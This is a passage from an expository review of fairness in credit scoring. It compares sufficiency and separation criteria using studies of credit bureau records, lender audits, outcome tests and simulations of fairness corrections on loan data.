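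The score's failure appears to matter even to a lender, who cares about loans and not phone bills. In the 2003 data, Black borrowers also did worse than predicted when the Federal Reserve Board counted only new loans and left out utility and medical accounts, although that evidence is more than 20 years old.

### What income and wealth explain

The base rates in the table differ enormously, which makes the conflict between the two criteria severe. One possible explanation for the differences is that some groups have less money. Bakker and colleagues tested this using delinquencies between 2004 and 2008, when most people in their main sample were in their twenties. The black-white gap in repayment over that period was 37 percentage points.

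Moving up one percentile in the income distribution goes with a 0.35-point higher chance of repaying, and white people were on average about 16 percentiles above black people. Income therefore accounts for about 5.5 points of the 37-point gap, or 15%. To allow for more complicated effects, such as an unstable income being worse than a steady one, a second calculation grouped people by their five-year path through the income distribution, with 100,000 possible paths. This raised the share explained only to 19%.

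Income and wealth together explain more of the gaps than income alone. They explained 33% of the black-white gap and 45% of the gap by parents' income among about 7,200 people who had also answered a detailed government survey of assets. The 45% partly reflects young people living at home, whose household wealth belongs to their parents, and it falls to 33% without them.

The gap also persists among people with high incomes. Among those who earned more than $300,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008, black people were 37 points more likely than white people to fall delinquent. This group is small and unusual, with only 4,100 people of all races.

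Bakker and colleagues conclude that income and wealth explain at most 10–35% of the repayment gaps by race, class and hometown. They call this an upper limit because people with higher incomes probably have other advantages that help them repay, and the calculation attributes the effect of those advantages to income. However, surveys measure wealth imprecisely, which tends to understate how much it explains. The 10–35% range is for early adulthood. For delinquencies between 2016 and 2020, people's incomes since 2004 explained 36% of the black-white gap and 45% of the gap by parents' income.

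Comparing people with the same score is more relevant to sufficiency. Among them, the black-white gap in repayment between 2004 and 2008 was 21 points, and average income explained a tenth of it. Adding applicants' income to the score would therefore probably not make it sufficient. Wealth might help more, but estimates of how much of the gap it explains range from 22% to 42% and rest on small samples.

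A parent's credit score was a better predictor than the person's own income, and explained 37% of the black-white gap. Bakker and colleagues also compared children who moved between counties at different ages, and found that those who spent more of their childhood in places where people repay were more likely to repay as adults. The pattern held between siblings. The researchers estimate that childhood exposure causes about half of the differences in repayment between hometowns, and that adult income plays only a small part in this.

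The researchers have less evidence about what children pick up from such places. Standard measures of financial literacy did not explain the gaps, and the researchers only suggest that differences in habits and norms might. A later section discusses the moral question of whether any of these causes would excuse unequal treatment.

### What the records cannot show

None of these studies included data on lending decisions. Besides the score, a lender may also consider income, savings or an applicant's history with the bank, which could reduce the score's errors or add to them. Mortgage research by Blattner and Nelson, covered in the next section, finds no failure of calibration, and the *Online Appendix* suggests that lenders' extra screening may be the reason. The published averages do not give the TPR or FPR at any cut-off, but they suggest that both are probably lower for black applicants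 at the cut-offs lenders commonly use.

The outcome is also not quite the one a lender wants to predict, because it covers all of a person's accounts. Applying the results to a new loan requires assuming that people default on it exactly when they fall behind on another account. This is more plausible for a small personal loan than for a mortgage, which many people will pay before anything else.

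The problem of selective labels is milder in credit bureau records than in a lender's own, because people who are refused one loan usually have other accounts that show how they handle debt. But someone whom lenders keep refusing has fewer accounts to fall behind on, and nobody can observe how that person would have handled the loans they didn't get.

The hardest problem is that the score may itself affect repayment. A person with a low score may pay more for a car loan and have no cheap way to borrow when the car breaks down. If they then miss a payment, the records will show a correct prediction, even if they would have paid on time with a higher score and a lower interest rate. Some of the measured difference in base rates could therefore result from past scores. Some people may also be classed as delinquent only because of the terms they were offered, which would distort the comparison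 of repayers' scores across groups.

Some evidence suggests that this is not the main cause of the gaps among young adults. The *Online Appendix* notes that phone and utility companies generally offer everyone the same terms, and that the government sets the terms of most student loans without regard to credit scores. Many early delinquencies are on these accounts. But an expensive car loan can leave someone unable to pay a phone bill, so standard terms for phone contracts do not rule out an effect. Measuring it would require comparing similar people who happened to receive different scores, which Bakker and colleagues leave to future research.

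## Audits of lenders' own loans

A lender's own files include the decision on each application, the price of each loan and the payments that followed, all of which the credit bureau studies lacked. But because of selective labels, auditors can use these files to test only some of the fairness criteria.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. PPV is 90% regardless of how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, but TPR and FPR depend on that number. If 30% of the 400 would have repaid, TPR is 82% and FPR is 18%. If 60% would have repaid, TPR is 69% and FPR is 27%.

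Audits tend to measure precision (PPV) largely for this reason, not necessarily because auditors think sufficiency is the fairer criterion. Auditors can also check whether borrowers with the same score or interest rate repaid equally often.

Credit modellers use the term "reject inference" for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The easiest approach is to leave these applicants out, but a score may be more or less accurate among approved applicants than among all applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked instead at how mortgage applicants handled their other debts. If a mortgage lender had checked someone's credit file and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, they counted the application as refused. They then checked whether the person fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

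More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file, and Stanford HAI, a research institute, says that default on loans such as car loans is very closely linked to default on mortgages. But the method assumes that refused applicants would have handled a mortgage as they handled their other debts. A study of a British lender instead used cases where chance helped decide who got a loan.

### Becker's outcome test

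The economist Gary Becker proposed a test for discrimination that avoids part of the problem. The older "benchmark" method compares approval rates for similar applicants from different groups, which can mislead if the lender knew something relevant that the researcher did not. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that adjusting for too many factors can also mislead. For example, if a lender relies on ZIP codes for no good reason, comparing only applicants from the same ZIP code will hide the harm.

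Becker's outcome test compares how often the weakest applicants a lender approves from each group repay their loans. If the lender holds one group to a higher standard, that group's weakest approved applicants should repay more often than those from other groups. The test is in effect a check of sufficiency at the cut-off, where repayment should not depend on group. It does not test separation, so the lender that scored people by neighbourhood would pass even though it refused most of one group's good borrowers.

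A lender that used race to predict repayment more accurately could also pass an outcome test at the margin. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) notes that such tests detect bias but not this "statistical discrimination".

The main difficulty is finding the marginal borrowers. Many studies have compared average default rates instead, but inframarginality makes that comparison unreliable. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* introduced one remedy, the threshold test. It fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each group's risk distribution and the standard applied to that group. The results depend on the model's assumptions about those distributions.

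If a lender prices loans according to risk, an auditor can compare profits instead. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans repaid in a single payment, loses everything on a default, and wants an average return of 8%. It must charge 13.7% to borrowers with a 5% chance of default and 27.1% to borrowers with a 15% chance. Loans to both groups then return 8% on average, although one group defaults three times as often. If the lender mistakenly puts the riskier group's chance of default at 12%, it charges them 22.7% and earns only 4.3% on their loans.

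A lender that prices accurately expects the same return from safe and risky borrowers, so a group's mix of the two should not affect its average return. A difference in average returns between groups can therefore reveal a mistake in the risk estimates, even when the groups have different distributions of risk. This reasoning holds if the market is competitive and the lender does not demand extra profit for taking risks.

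### Returns on 79,251 personal loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a large American online lending platform. Their main data covered 79,251 unsecured three-year loans from 2019. An algorithm made all the approval and pricing decisions, and the researchers had every variable it used to estimate risk.

The platform did not know borrowers' race or gender, so it estimated the probability of each race from surnames and locations, and of each gender from first names. The researchers used these probabilities as weights, so one borrower could count partly towards several groups. For each group they calculated the annualized internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the present value of the payments received equals the amount lent.

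| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return to lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

PPV was 86.6% for black borrowers and 89.3% for white borrowers, but inframarginality could have caused that gap even if the risk estimates were perfect. The returns are better evidence of mispricing. Black borrowers paid almost the same average rate as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often. Men also paid almost the same rate as women but defaulted more often. Black borrowers and men therefore got cheaper loans relative to their risk.

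Coots and colleagues suspected that the lender's model misjudged risk. The lender withheld its risk score, so they built their own model from the same variables, without race or gender. This model's risk estimates were accurate for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but clearly too low for black borrowers. The estimates were accurate for men and slightly too high for women.

The researchers also used the interest rate as a stand-in for the lender's hidden score, since borrowers judged riskier should be charged more. At the same rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. This comparison tests sufficiency, and the result suggests that the lender's own model had the same faults as the reconstruction. Regulators could repeat the test without access to a lender's model.

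The finding agrees with the population records. It also addresses a doubt about those records, which counted default on any of a borrower's accounts, because the outcome here was default on the loan itself. The model also used much more information than a credit score.

### What happens when the model knows race and gender

When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its estimates became calibrated for every group they tested, but its ability to rank borrowers hardly changed. About two times in three, with or without these variables, the model estimated a higher risk for a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than for one who repaid.

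Using the new model would have lowered approval rates by about 3 percentage points for black applicants and half a point for men, and raised them by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stayed about the same for everyone else. These estimates are only illustrative because American law does not allow a lender to use such a model.

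The change would improve sufficiency but probably lower the TPR for black applicants. Most of the platform's borrowers repay, so many of the black applicants who lost approval would probably have repaid. Coots and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, and loan records alone would not be enough to do so.

### Other explanations for the gap in returns

The lender was averse to risk and set a higher target return for riskier loans, so it might have accepted lower returns from some groups because they were safer. But its targets for black borrowers and men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to them. Risk aversion should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable.

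Black borrowers and men may also have been less profitable because they shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Coots and colleagues tested this with 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated the return on each loan from its size, its interest rate and the applicant's risk, then calculated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. Black borrowers and men would still have brought in less profit. This check is weaker than the one on risk aversion because it uses the results of loans people took out to predict returns on loans nobody took out.

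The study also has some broader limits:

- The inferred race and gender are sometimes wrong. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such errors can make racial gaps look much smaller than they are. Their results were similar when they assigned each borrower to the single most likely group.
- The profit test covers pricing, not approvals. If the lender refused black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, returns would be equal and the test would detect nothing.
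- The loans came from one platform. Coots and colleagues expect similar results elsewhere, and cite studies in which business credit scores understated the risk of minority owners and consumer scores overstated that of women with subprime credit.

### A British lender with randomly assigned staff

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied approval decisions on 45,507 first-time applications, made from 2012 to 2014, to a British lender that offered small, short-term and very expensive loans. The average first loan was about £290, with an APR of 663%, and 35% of first loans ended in default. The lender's loan examiners could approve or refuse an applicant but had no control over the amount or price.

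Each branch assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, so the assignment was close to random. Native-born applicants could get any examiner on duty, while immigrants got one of the same background. Some examiners were much more lenient than others, so whether a borderline applicant got a loan depended partly on which examiner they were assigned.

Suppose a strict and a lenient examiner each see 1,000 similar applicants. The strict one makes 600 loans, which earn £150,000 in total, and the lenient one makes 700, which earn £180,000. The extra 100 borrowers are the marginal ones, and they earned the lender £30,000, or £300 each. Safe applicants whom both examiners would approve and weak applicants whom both would refuse cancel out. The method therefore avoids the problem of inframarginality and does not require the outcomes of people whom nobody would approve. It assumes that the lenient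 examiner would approve everyone the strict one would.

The lender earned £197 from each marginal native-born applicant over their whole relationship, and £570 more from each marginal immigrant. It earned £340 from each marginal younger applicant and £348 more from each marginal older one. The difference between women and men was not significant. The results imply that examiners held immigrants and older people to a higher standard, but the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about £230 to £910 for the immigrant gap and about £30 to £670 for the age gap.

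Comparing average borrowers would have given quite different results. The immigrant gap would have been £102 and the age gap £88, and women would have appeared to face bias.

Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias to how the lender paid its loan examiners. Examiners' bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months, but most of the lender's profit came from customers who borrowed again over the next year or two. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run, so examiners had a financial reason to refuse them.

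The examiners' decisions fit this explanation. The second most lenient fifth of examiners had a default rate 2.3 percentage points lower than the most lenient fifth, but earned the lender £29 less per applicant. The researchers estimate that a machine-learning rule based on long-run profit would have raised earnings per applicant by over 21% and removed the bias.

When they repeated the outcome test using default on the first loan, they found no significant difference between groups. This is weak evidence that the groups were the same, because marginal older applicants defaulted 14.4 points less often than younger ones, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Still, an audit's conclusion could depend on the outcome it uses. An auditor who looked only at early repayment might have found no bias at this lender, while one who looked at long-run profit would have found it. It is less clear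 how much the refused applicants lost, because the loans were expensive.

### Noisier scores for mortgage applicants

Credit scores can also be less informative about one group than another. Blattner and Nelson studied this using credit files for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They inferred race from names and addresses and combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one group. They measured accuracy among mortgage applicants as the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. VantageScore 3.0's accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

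Because they had tracked how refused applicants repaid their other debts, they could also plot TPR against FPR for every possible cut-off. The curves for minority and low-income applicants were clearly lower. If a lender chose cut-offs that gave minority and other applicants the same FPR, it would generally approve a smaller share of the minority applicants who would repay. This comes closer to testing separation than anything in the other two studies, although it tests the score and not lenders' actual decisions.

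Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit file. Building a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, made almost no difference to the gap in accuracy between the groups.

The contents of the files mattered much more. The accuracy measure was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before. These differences in the files accounted for about half of the gap in accuracy between groups. Most of the rest was among people with no past defaults, perhaps because minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans did not help.

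### Noise and calibration

Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of this study as finding no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. But in the 2021 version, Blattner and Nelson found that people with the same VantageScore defaulted at different rates in different groups, so the raw score was not sufficient. Their simulations showed that noise alone could produce this pattern, without any systematic error for or against a group.

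Suppose each score equals a person's true creditworthiness plus a random error that averages zero. In a group with low average creditworthiness, a high score is more likely to result from an upward error. High scorers in that group will therefore repay less often than people with the same scores in a group with a higher average. A lender that knows how noisy the scores are can correct for this by moving each score towards its group's average. The corrected scores are calibrated but closer together.

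This bunching can lower a group's TPR even if its base rate is the same as another group's. For example, take two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with a base rate of 70%. In the first group, credit files are detailed enough for the lender to identify 600 strong applicants, who each have a 90% chance of repaying, and 400 weak ones, who each have a 40% chance. The second group has the same mix of people, but its files are thin, so a third of the strong applicants look weak and a quarter of the weak ones look strong. Those who look strong repay 80% of the time, and those who look weak repay 60% of the time. The lender scores each applicant at the actual repayment rate of people whose files look like theirs, and approves anyone who scores above 75%.

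| | Detailed files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 600 at 90%, 400 at 40% | 500 at 80%, 500 at 60% |
| Approved | 600 | 500 |
| PPV | 90% | 80% |
| FOR | 40% | 60% |
| TPR | 77% | 57% |
| FPR | 20% | 33% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups and the cut-off is the same, but good borrowers with thin files are much less likely to get a loan, and recalibrating the scores would not help them.

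Noise can raise TPR as well as lower it. If the cut-off were 55%, the lender would approve everyone with a thin file, and that group's TPR would be 100%, compared with 77% for the other group.

### How much noise costs mortgage applicants

To estimate the effect on mortgage approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how often marginal borrowers defaulted. They used the timing of inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve poorer areas. Banks lend more in those areas shortly before an inspection. If a bank makes ten extra loans at that time and has three extra defaults, the default rate among marginal borrowers is 30%. In the study, the rates for refinancing loans were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. Becker's test therefore gave no evidence that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard.

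Blattner and Nelson then fitted a model of lending to these rates and other features of the data. In the model, the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Banks approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. If the scores had been equally precise for both groups, minority approvals would have risen by 8 percentage points, about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would have come from fewer refusals of people whose true risk was acceptable.

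For low-income applicants, however, the same improvement would have raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because banks would also have made fewer mistaken approvals. Banks already use information from outside the credit score, and when the researchers removed it from the model, mistaken refusals rose most among disadvantaged applicants. All these figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that risk and errors follow normal distributions.

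### Why the audits disagree

Coots and colleagues found that pricing favoured black borrowers, Dobbie and colleagues found that examiners treated immigrants less favourably, and Blattner and Nelson found no sign that minorities were held to a different standard. These results conflict less than they appear to.

The studies covered different groups. In the population records, the score erred in opposite directions for black and Asian people, so combining all minorities into one category would partly cancel out the measured gaps. Errors in inferred race would shrink them further.

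Another difference is that the American platform's algorithm set prices from estimates of default, whereas the British examiners used their own judgement and had a reason to avoid early defaults. Banks' extra screening may also narrow differences in repayment, but not reliably. Bakker and colleagues cite two studies in which black borrowers fell behind on mortgages more often than white borrowers with similar scores.

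A score can be both miscalibrated and noisy. A model may underestimate the average risk of black applicants and still fail to identify which of them are good borrowers. The remedies have opposite effects on approvals. Adding race to the platform's model would have lowered black approval rates by about 3 points, whereas making credit scores as precise for minority mortgage applicants as for others would have raised their approval rate by 8 points.

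## Simulations on past loan data

Researchers can also apply a new approval rule to records of past loans and work out whom the lender would have approved and how much it would have earned. This lets them estimate what each fairness criterion would cost before any lender adopts it. The estimate assumes that the new rule would not have changed how people repaid. Most of the data sets also cover only people who received a loan, because lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

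### Five rules on the 2003 credit records

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* contains an early example using the 2003 TransUnion records. The imagined lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, the overall repayment rate at a score of 620. Approving a defaulter therefore costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay. Hardt and colleagues worked out the most profitable way to follow each of five rules.

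| Rule | What is equal across racial groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Repayment rate at the cut-off | 100% |
| Race-blind | Cut-off score | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 92.8% |
| Separation | TPR and FPR | 80.2% |
| Independence | Approval rate | 69.8% |

The maximum-profit rule gives each group its own cut-off, the score at which 82% of that group's borrowers repay. In effect, this corrects for the score's failure to satisfy sufficiency for marginal borrowers. The lender gains very little from the correction, because a single cut-off of 620 for everyone loses only 0.7% of the profit.

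Under both of these rules, black people who would repay were much less likely to qualify than other repayers. Independence reversed the difference. A lender that approves the same share of every group has to accept lower-ranked applicants in a group where fewer people repay, so it approves a larger share of that group's repayers.

The cut-offs followed the same order. Within each racial group, the equal opportunity cut-off and the average cut-off under separation both fell between the cut-offs for maximum profit and independence. For black applicants, maximum profit gave the strictest cut-off and independence the most lenient.

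Separation cost almost three times as much as equal opportunity because the score predicted repayment better for white people than for any other group. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that extra accuracy to refuse more white defaulters. Separation also requires equal FPRs, so the lender's decisions about every group must be as inaccurate as those about the group whose repayment is hardest to predict. To satisfy separation, the method uses two cut-offs per group, with a lottery for applicants who score between them. Separation also made loans slightly harder to get for repayers of every race than equal opportunity did.

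None of the five rules requires equal PPV and FOR. When Benger and Ligett imposed that condition on the same data, approvals of black people fell by about half. Equal opportunity, by contrast, makes it easier for black people who would repay to qualify.

The profit shares are only illustrative because they count default on any account, not just on a new loan, and treat every loan as having the same size and price.

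### Seven data sets and eight corrections

Kozodoi and colleagues ran a broader experiment on seven sets of loan records, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. They started with scoring models that had no fairness requirement and tried eight ways of making them fairer. Two change the training data, three change how the model learns, and three adjust its scores or decisions afterwards.

All eight methods lowered profit on average, by between 4% and 60%. An adaptation of Hardt and colleagues' method for separation lowered it the most, and also made separation slightly worse. Results for two of the other methods show that measures of the criteria can change in opposite directions or in the same direction. Reject option classification approves younger applicants and refuses older ones when their predicted chance of repaying is close to 50%. Reweighing resamples the training data until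 age and repayment look unrelated, then trains the model on the resampled data.

The table gives the gaps between the age groups in percentage points.

| Data set (size) | Separation gap, original | Reject option | Reweighing | PPV gap, original | Reject option | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (1,000) | 19.8 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 21.2 | 15.6 |
| Benelux (3,123) | 27.4 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
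| Taiwan (23,531) | 8.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| UK (30,000) | 21.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| PAKDD contest (50,000) | 40.7 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit (150,000) | 14.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Home Credit (307,511) | 24.4 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Reject option classification narrowed the separation gap and widened the PPV gap in all seven data sets, as one would expect from the impossibility proofs. It also reduced profit by 31% on average.

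Reweighing narrowed both gaps in every data set except the German one, and reduced profit by an average of 23%. This is consistent with the proofs, which rule out closing both gaps completely but not shrinking two large ones. Sufficiency requires equal FOR as well as equal PPV, and the experiment did not measure FOR.

Kozodoi and colleagues nevertheless report that reweighing made sufficiency 38% worse on average. The figure is probably this large because they averaged percentage changes, which can be enormous when the original gap is tiny. A PPV gap that grows from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points counts as 300% worse, although few borrowers would notice.

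Their measure of separation has a more serious flaw. It averages the gap in TPR and the gap in FPR, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In the earlier example of detailed and thin credit files, applicants with thin files had a TPR 20 points lower and an FPR 13 points higher. That lender treated the two groups very differently, among both good and bad borrowers, but its separation gap on this measure would be only about 3 points.

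The same flaw helps explain the rank correlation of 0.95 between separation and independence, one of the study's main findings. If half of each group would repay, the two measures are identical by definition. The 0.95 correlation is therefore weak evidence that a lender can satisfy both criteria at once. The correlation between separation and sufficiency was slightly negative, at −0.13.

The profit figures also depend on unusual assumptions. A repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent, and a default loses only 27.5% on average because more than half of defaulters eventually pay everything back. The profit formula also subtracts the interest lost on refused applicants who would have repaid. As a result, refusing someone who would repay costs nearly twice as much as approving a defaulter, although for most lenders the second mistake is more expensive. In the UK data, only 4% of borrowers defaulted,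 yet every method refused about 45% of applicants, so at least nine in ten of those refused would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination cheaply. Reducing the separation gap to below 20 points cost about 5% of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35%. But 20 points is a lenient target, which the original models already met on average in three of the seven data sets.

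### Combining corrections

Later studies tried more methods and combinations of methods. Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, tested 12 methods on the German data and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again comparing people under 25 with everyone else. Accuracy and profit fell overall. Three methods passed all five fairness tests on the Romanian loans, which Moldovan found surprising because the criteria are supposed to conflict. However, two of the tests concerned separation, two concerned independence, one measured inequality between individuals, and none measured sufficiency. The tests also allowed gaps of up to 10 percentage points.

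The profit figures in this study are hard to interpret because Moldovan multiplied TPR by a gain of 0.34 and subtracted FPR times a loss of 0.9, without accounting for how many more borrowers repay than default. Only 5.7% of the Romanian borrowers defaulted, so a bank that approved them all would earn about 27% on the money it lent, but the formula gives it a loss of 56%.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, combined pairs of corrections that act at different stages, such as one that changes the training data and another that adjusts the final decisions. A pair sometimes did better than either method alone. In the German data, a model with a built-in fairness constraint classified 65% of applicants correctly. Recalibrating its scores separately for each age group raised this to 70%, the highest accuracy of any method or pair when age was the only protected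 attribute.

But 70% of the people in the German data repaid, so a lender that approved everyone would also have been right 70% of the time, and would have satisfied separation. Another pair had a separation gap of only 3 points, compared with 27 and 11 for its two parts, but was right about only 37% of applicants. The researchers chose cut-offs to balance accuracy between the groups rather than to maximise overall accuracy, which may explain some of the low figures. They also report that a lender could reduce the separation gap by about a third while losing less than 2% in accuracy.

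Their separation measure is unreliable too. As printed, the formula gives a perfect score of zero when one group's TPR and FPR are both 20 points lower than the other's. This pattern is common when a lender applies one cut-off to groups with different base rates. The researchers focused on separation and accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about what happens to sufficiency when a lender combines corrections.

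Small samples make all these comparisons less certain. Many studies use the German data set, but it has only about 190 people under 25. If a researcher sets aside 30% of the records for testing, the test set contains fewer than 60 of them, and different decisions about just a few can change the ranking of the methods.

### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

Hurlin and colleagues address this uncertainty with a statistical test. To test separation, they divide people into repayers and defaulters. Within each group, they count how many men and women the model approves, and compare the counts with those expected if approval did not depend on gender. They square each difference, divide it by the expected count and add up the results. They treat a total too large to attribute to chance as evidence of unfairness. Their test for sufficiency is much like VantageScore's, but compares men with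 women.

The researchers applied the tests to six models of the German data, which includes 310 women and 690 men. About 35% of the women defaulted, compared with 28% of the men. When the models could use gender, all six failed the test for independence, two failed separation, and one failed sufficiency. After the researchers removed gender, five of the models passed every test, and the sixth, a neural network, failed only independence.

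A model can pass both tests without satisfying both sufficiency and separation. As Hurlin and colleagues point out, the impossibility theorem concerns the true probabilities, whereas a test on a limited sample may fail to detect a gap. Only 109 women in the data defaulted, so if a model approved about half of all defaulters, the FPRs of men and women would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers also tested the models on the same loans they had used to train them.

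A small change in how the researchers built one model altered the result. They trained a second decision tree on the same variables, without gender, but searched a different range of settings for its size and shape. This tree was somewhat less accurate and failed the tests for independence, separation and equal opportunity. It still passed the test for sufficiency, so an auditor's verdict would have depended on which criterion they used.

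To find which variables were responsible, the researchers gave every applicant the same value for one variable, left the model otherwise unchanged, and repeated the test. If the model then passed, they treated that variable as a possible cause. For independence this identified six variables:

- the length of the loan
- its purpose
- credit history
- savings
- the state of the applicant's current account
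- whether the applicant had a telephone.

The model passed once the researchers treated everyone as having no telephone, and its ability to rank borrowers hardly changed. Deleting a variable and retraining the model worked less well, because the new model sometimes produced the same result using other variables. It failed again after the researchers deleted credit history, purpose or savings.

A lender could use this method without rebuilding its model, but the telephone result may be due to chance. Having a telephone was only weakly related to gender or default. The researchers tried many variables and values and kept those that passed, so some probably passed by luck. A proper test would apply the altered model to new applicants.

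Hurlin and colleagues also repeated the exercise on 25,983 Taiwanese credit card customers, testing the models on 8,575 people left out of training. Most models passed most of the tests, which they attribute to a weak relationship between gender and default in these data. Sufficiency and separation barely conflict when base rates are nearly equal, so the Taiwanese results cannot show how a lender would fare with the much larger differences in American credit records.

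### Similar calibration, different errors

The conflict is clearer in a much larger data set. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) trained a model on 1,344,936 completed loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, made between 2007 and 2018. At each predicted level of risk, borrowers with low, middle and high incomes defaulted at almost the same rate, so the score was close to sufficient with respect to income.

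The errors were far from equal. The model classed 44% of defaulters who earned more than $100,000 as safe, compared with 27% of those who earned less than $50,000. If a lender had used these predictions to approve loans, those figures would be its FPRs. (Boddupalli counts default as the positive outcome, and so describes the 17-point gap as a failure of equal opportunity.)

When Boddupalli removed income from the model, the gap fell to 7.5 points. Removing the interest rate as well reduced it to 3.6 points. LendingClub had charged high earners lower rates, even those who later defaulted, so the rate contained information about income. Most of the remaining gap came from loan size, which tends to rise with income, and from home ownership.

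Removing income probably made the score less sufficient, but the experiment does not measure by how much. The figures also cover only one side of separation, because Boddupalli does not report how often the model wrongly classed repayers as risky. All the borrowers had received loans, so the pattern could differ among people LendingClub refused.

### How far refused applicants are from approval

Equal PPV concerns only the people a lender approves. Suppose a lender requires a 75% chance of repayment. In one group, most refused applicants have a 70% chance, and in another, most have a 50% chance. Both groups could have the same PPV, but refused applicants in the second would have to improve their finances much more to get a loan. Equal FOR would rule out this example, but it would not guarantee equal effort, because the same improvement in a score can be harder for some people to achieve.

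Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measured this effort as the smallest change in an applicant's circumstances that would reverse a refusal. They weighted each kind of change by its difficulty. They allowed some changes in their model, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, but not others, such as a different loan purpose.

The researchers used 9,195 American mortgages from 2018, of which about 93% were repaid among both women and men. Women had similar credit scores to men but lower incomes. The researchers trained separate models to equalise approval rates, error rates or PPV. They call all three criteria "predictive parity". One model reduced the PPV gap to half a percentage point with almost no loss of accuracy. Under every criterion, refused women still needed to make larger changes than refused men to be approved.

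Adding a penalty for unequal effort cut the gap by more than half, with little effect on accuracy. A version that accounted for knock-on effects, such as higher income lowering the debt-to-income ratio, cut the gap by more than 90% but made predictions noticeably worse.

Every "refused" applicant in this study actually received a mortgage. "Refused" means that the model gave them less than a 50% chance of repaying. The original model classified only 72% of borrowers correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for 93%. Most of the people the model refused therefore repaid, and they may not resemble the applicants that real mortgage lenders turn away. The effort gap also varied considerably between runs and depended on the weights.

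### When better predictions widen a gap

A more accurate model can increase differences between groups. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied American mortgages and found that machine learning improved predictions but widened the gap in interest rates between white and Asian borrowers on one side and black and Hispanic borrowers on the other. Fang and colleagues note that it also expanded credit overall in their simulated market.

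In an invented example, a simple model predicts a 10% risk of default for everyone in two equal-sized groups. A more flexible model predicts a 6% risk for half of these people and a 14% risk for the other half. The lower-risk half includes 60% of Group 1 but only 40% of Group 2. The flexible model's average predicted risk is therefore 9.2% for Group 1 and 10.8% for Group 2, so a lender that uses it to price by risk will charge Group 2 more on average.

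The flexible model's score is sufficient, unlike the simple model's, but it is further from balance. People who would repay have the same predicted risk in both groups under the simple model, while under the flexible model their predicted risk averages 9.0% in Group 1 and 10.6% in Group 2.

The effect can also go the other way. The machine-learning model of default described earlier improved the credit standing of young and minority borrowers. Whether extra accuracy helps a group therefore depends on what the new model reveals about its members.

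### When a loan changes the next score

Most of these experiments stop once the borrower repays or defaults. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues considered what happens afterwards. Moldovan notes in discussing their work that a borrower who defaults becomes less creditworthy. A rule that increases lending to a disadvantaged group may therefore lower the group's later scores.

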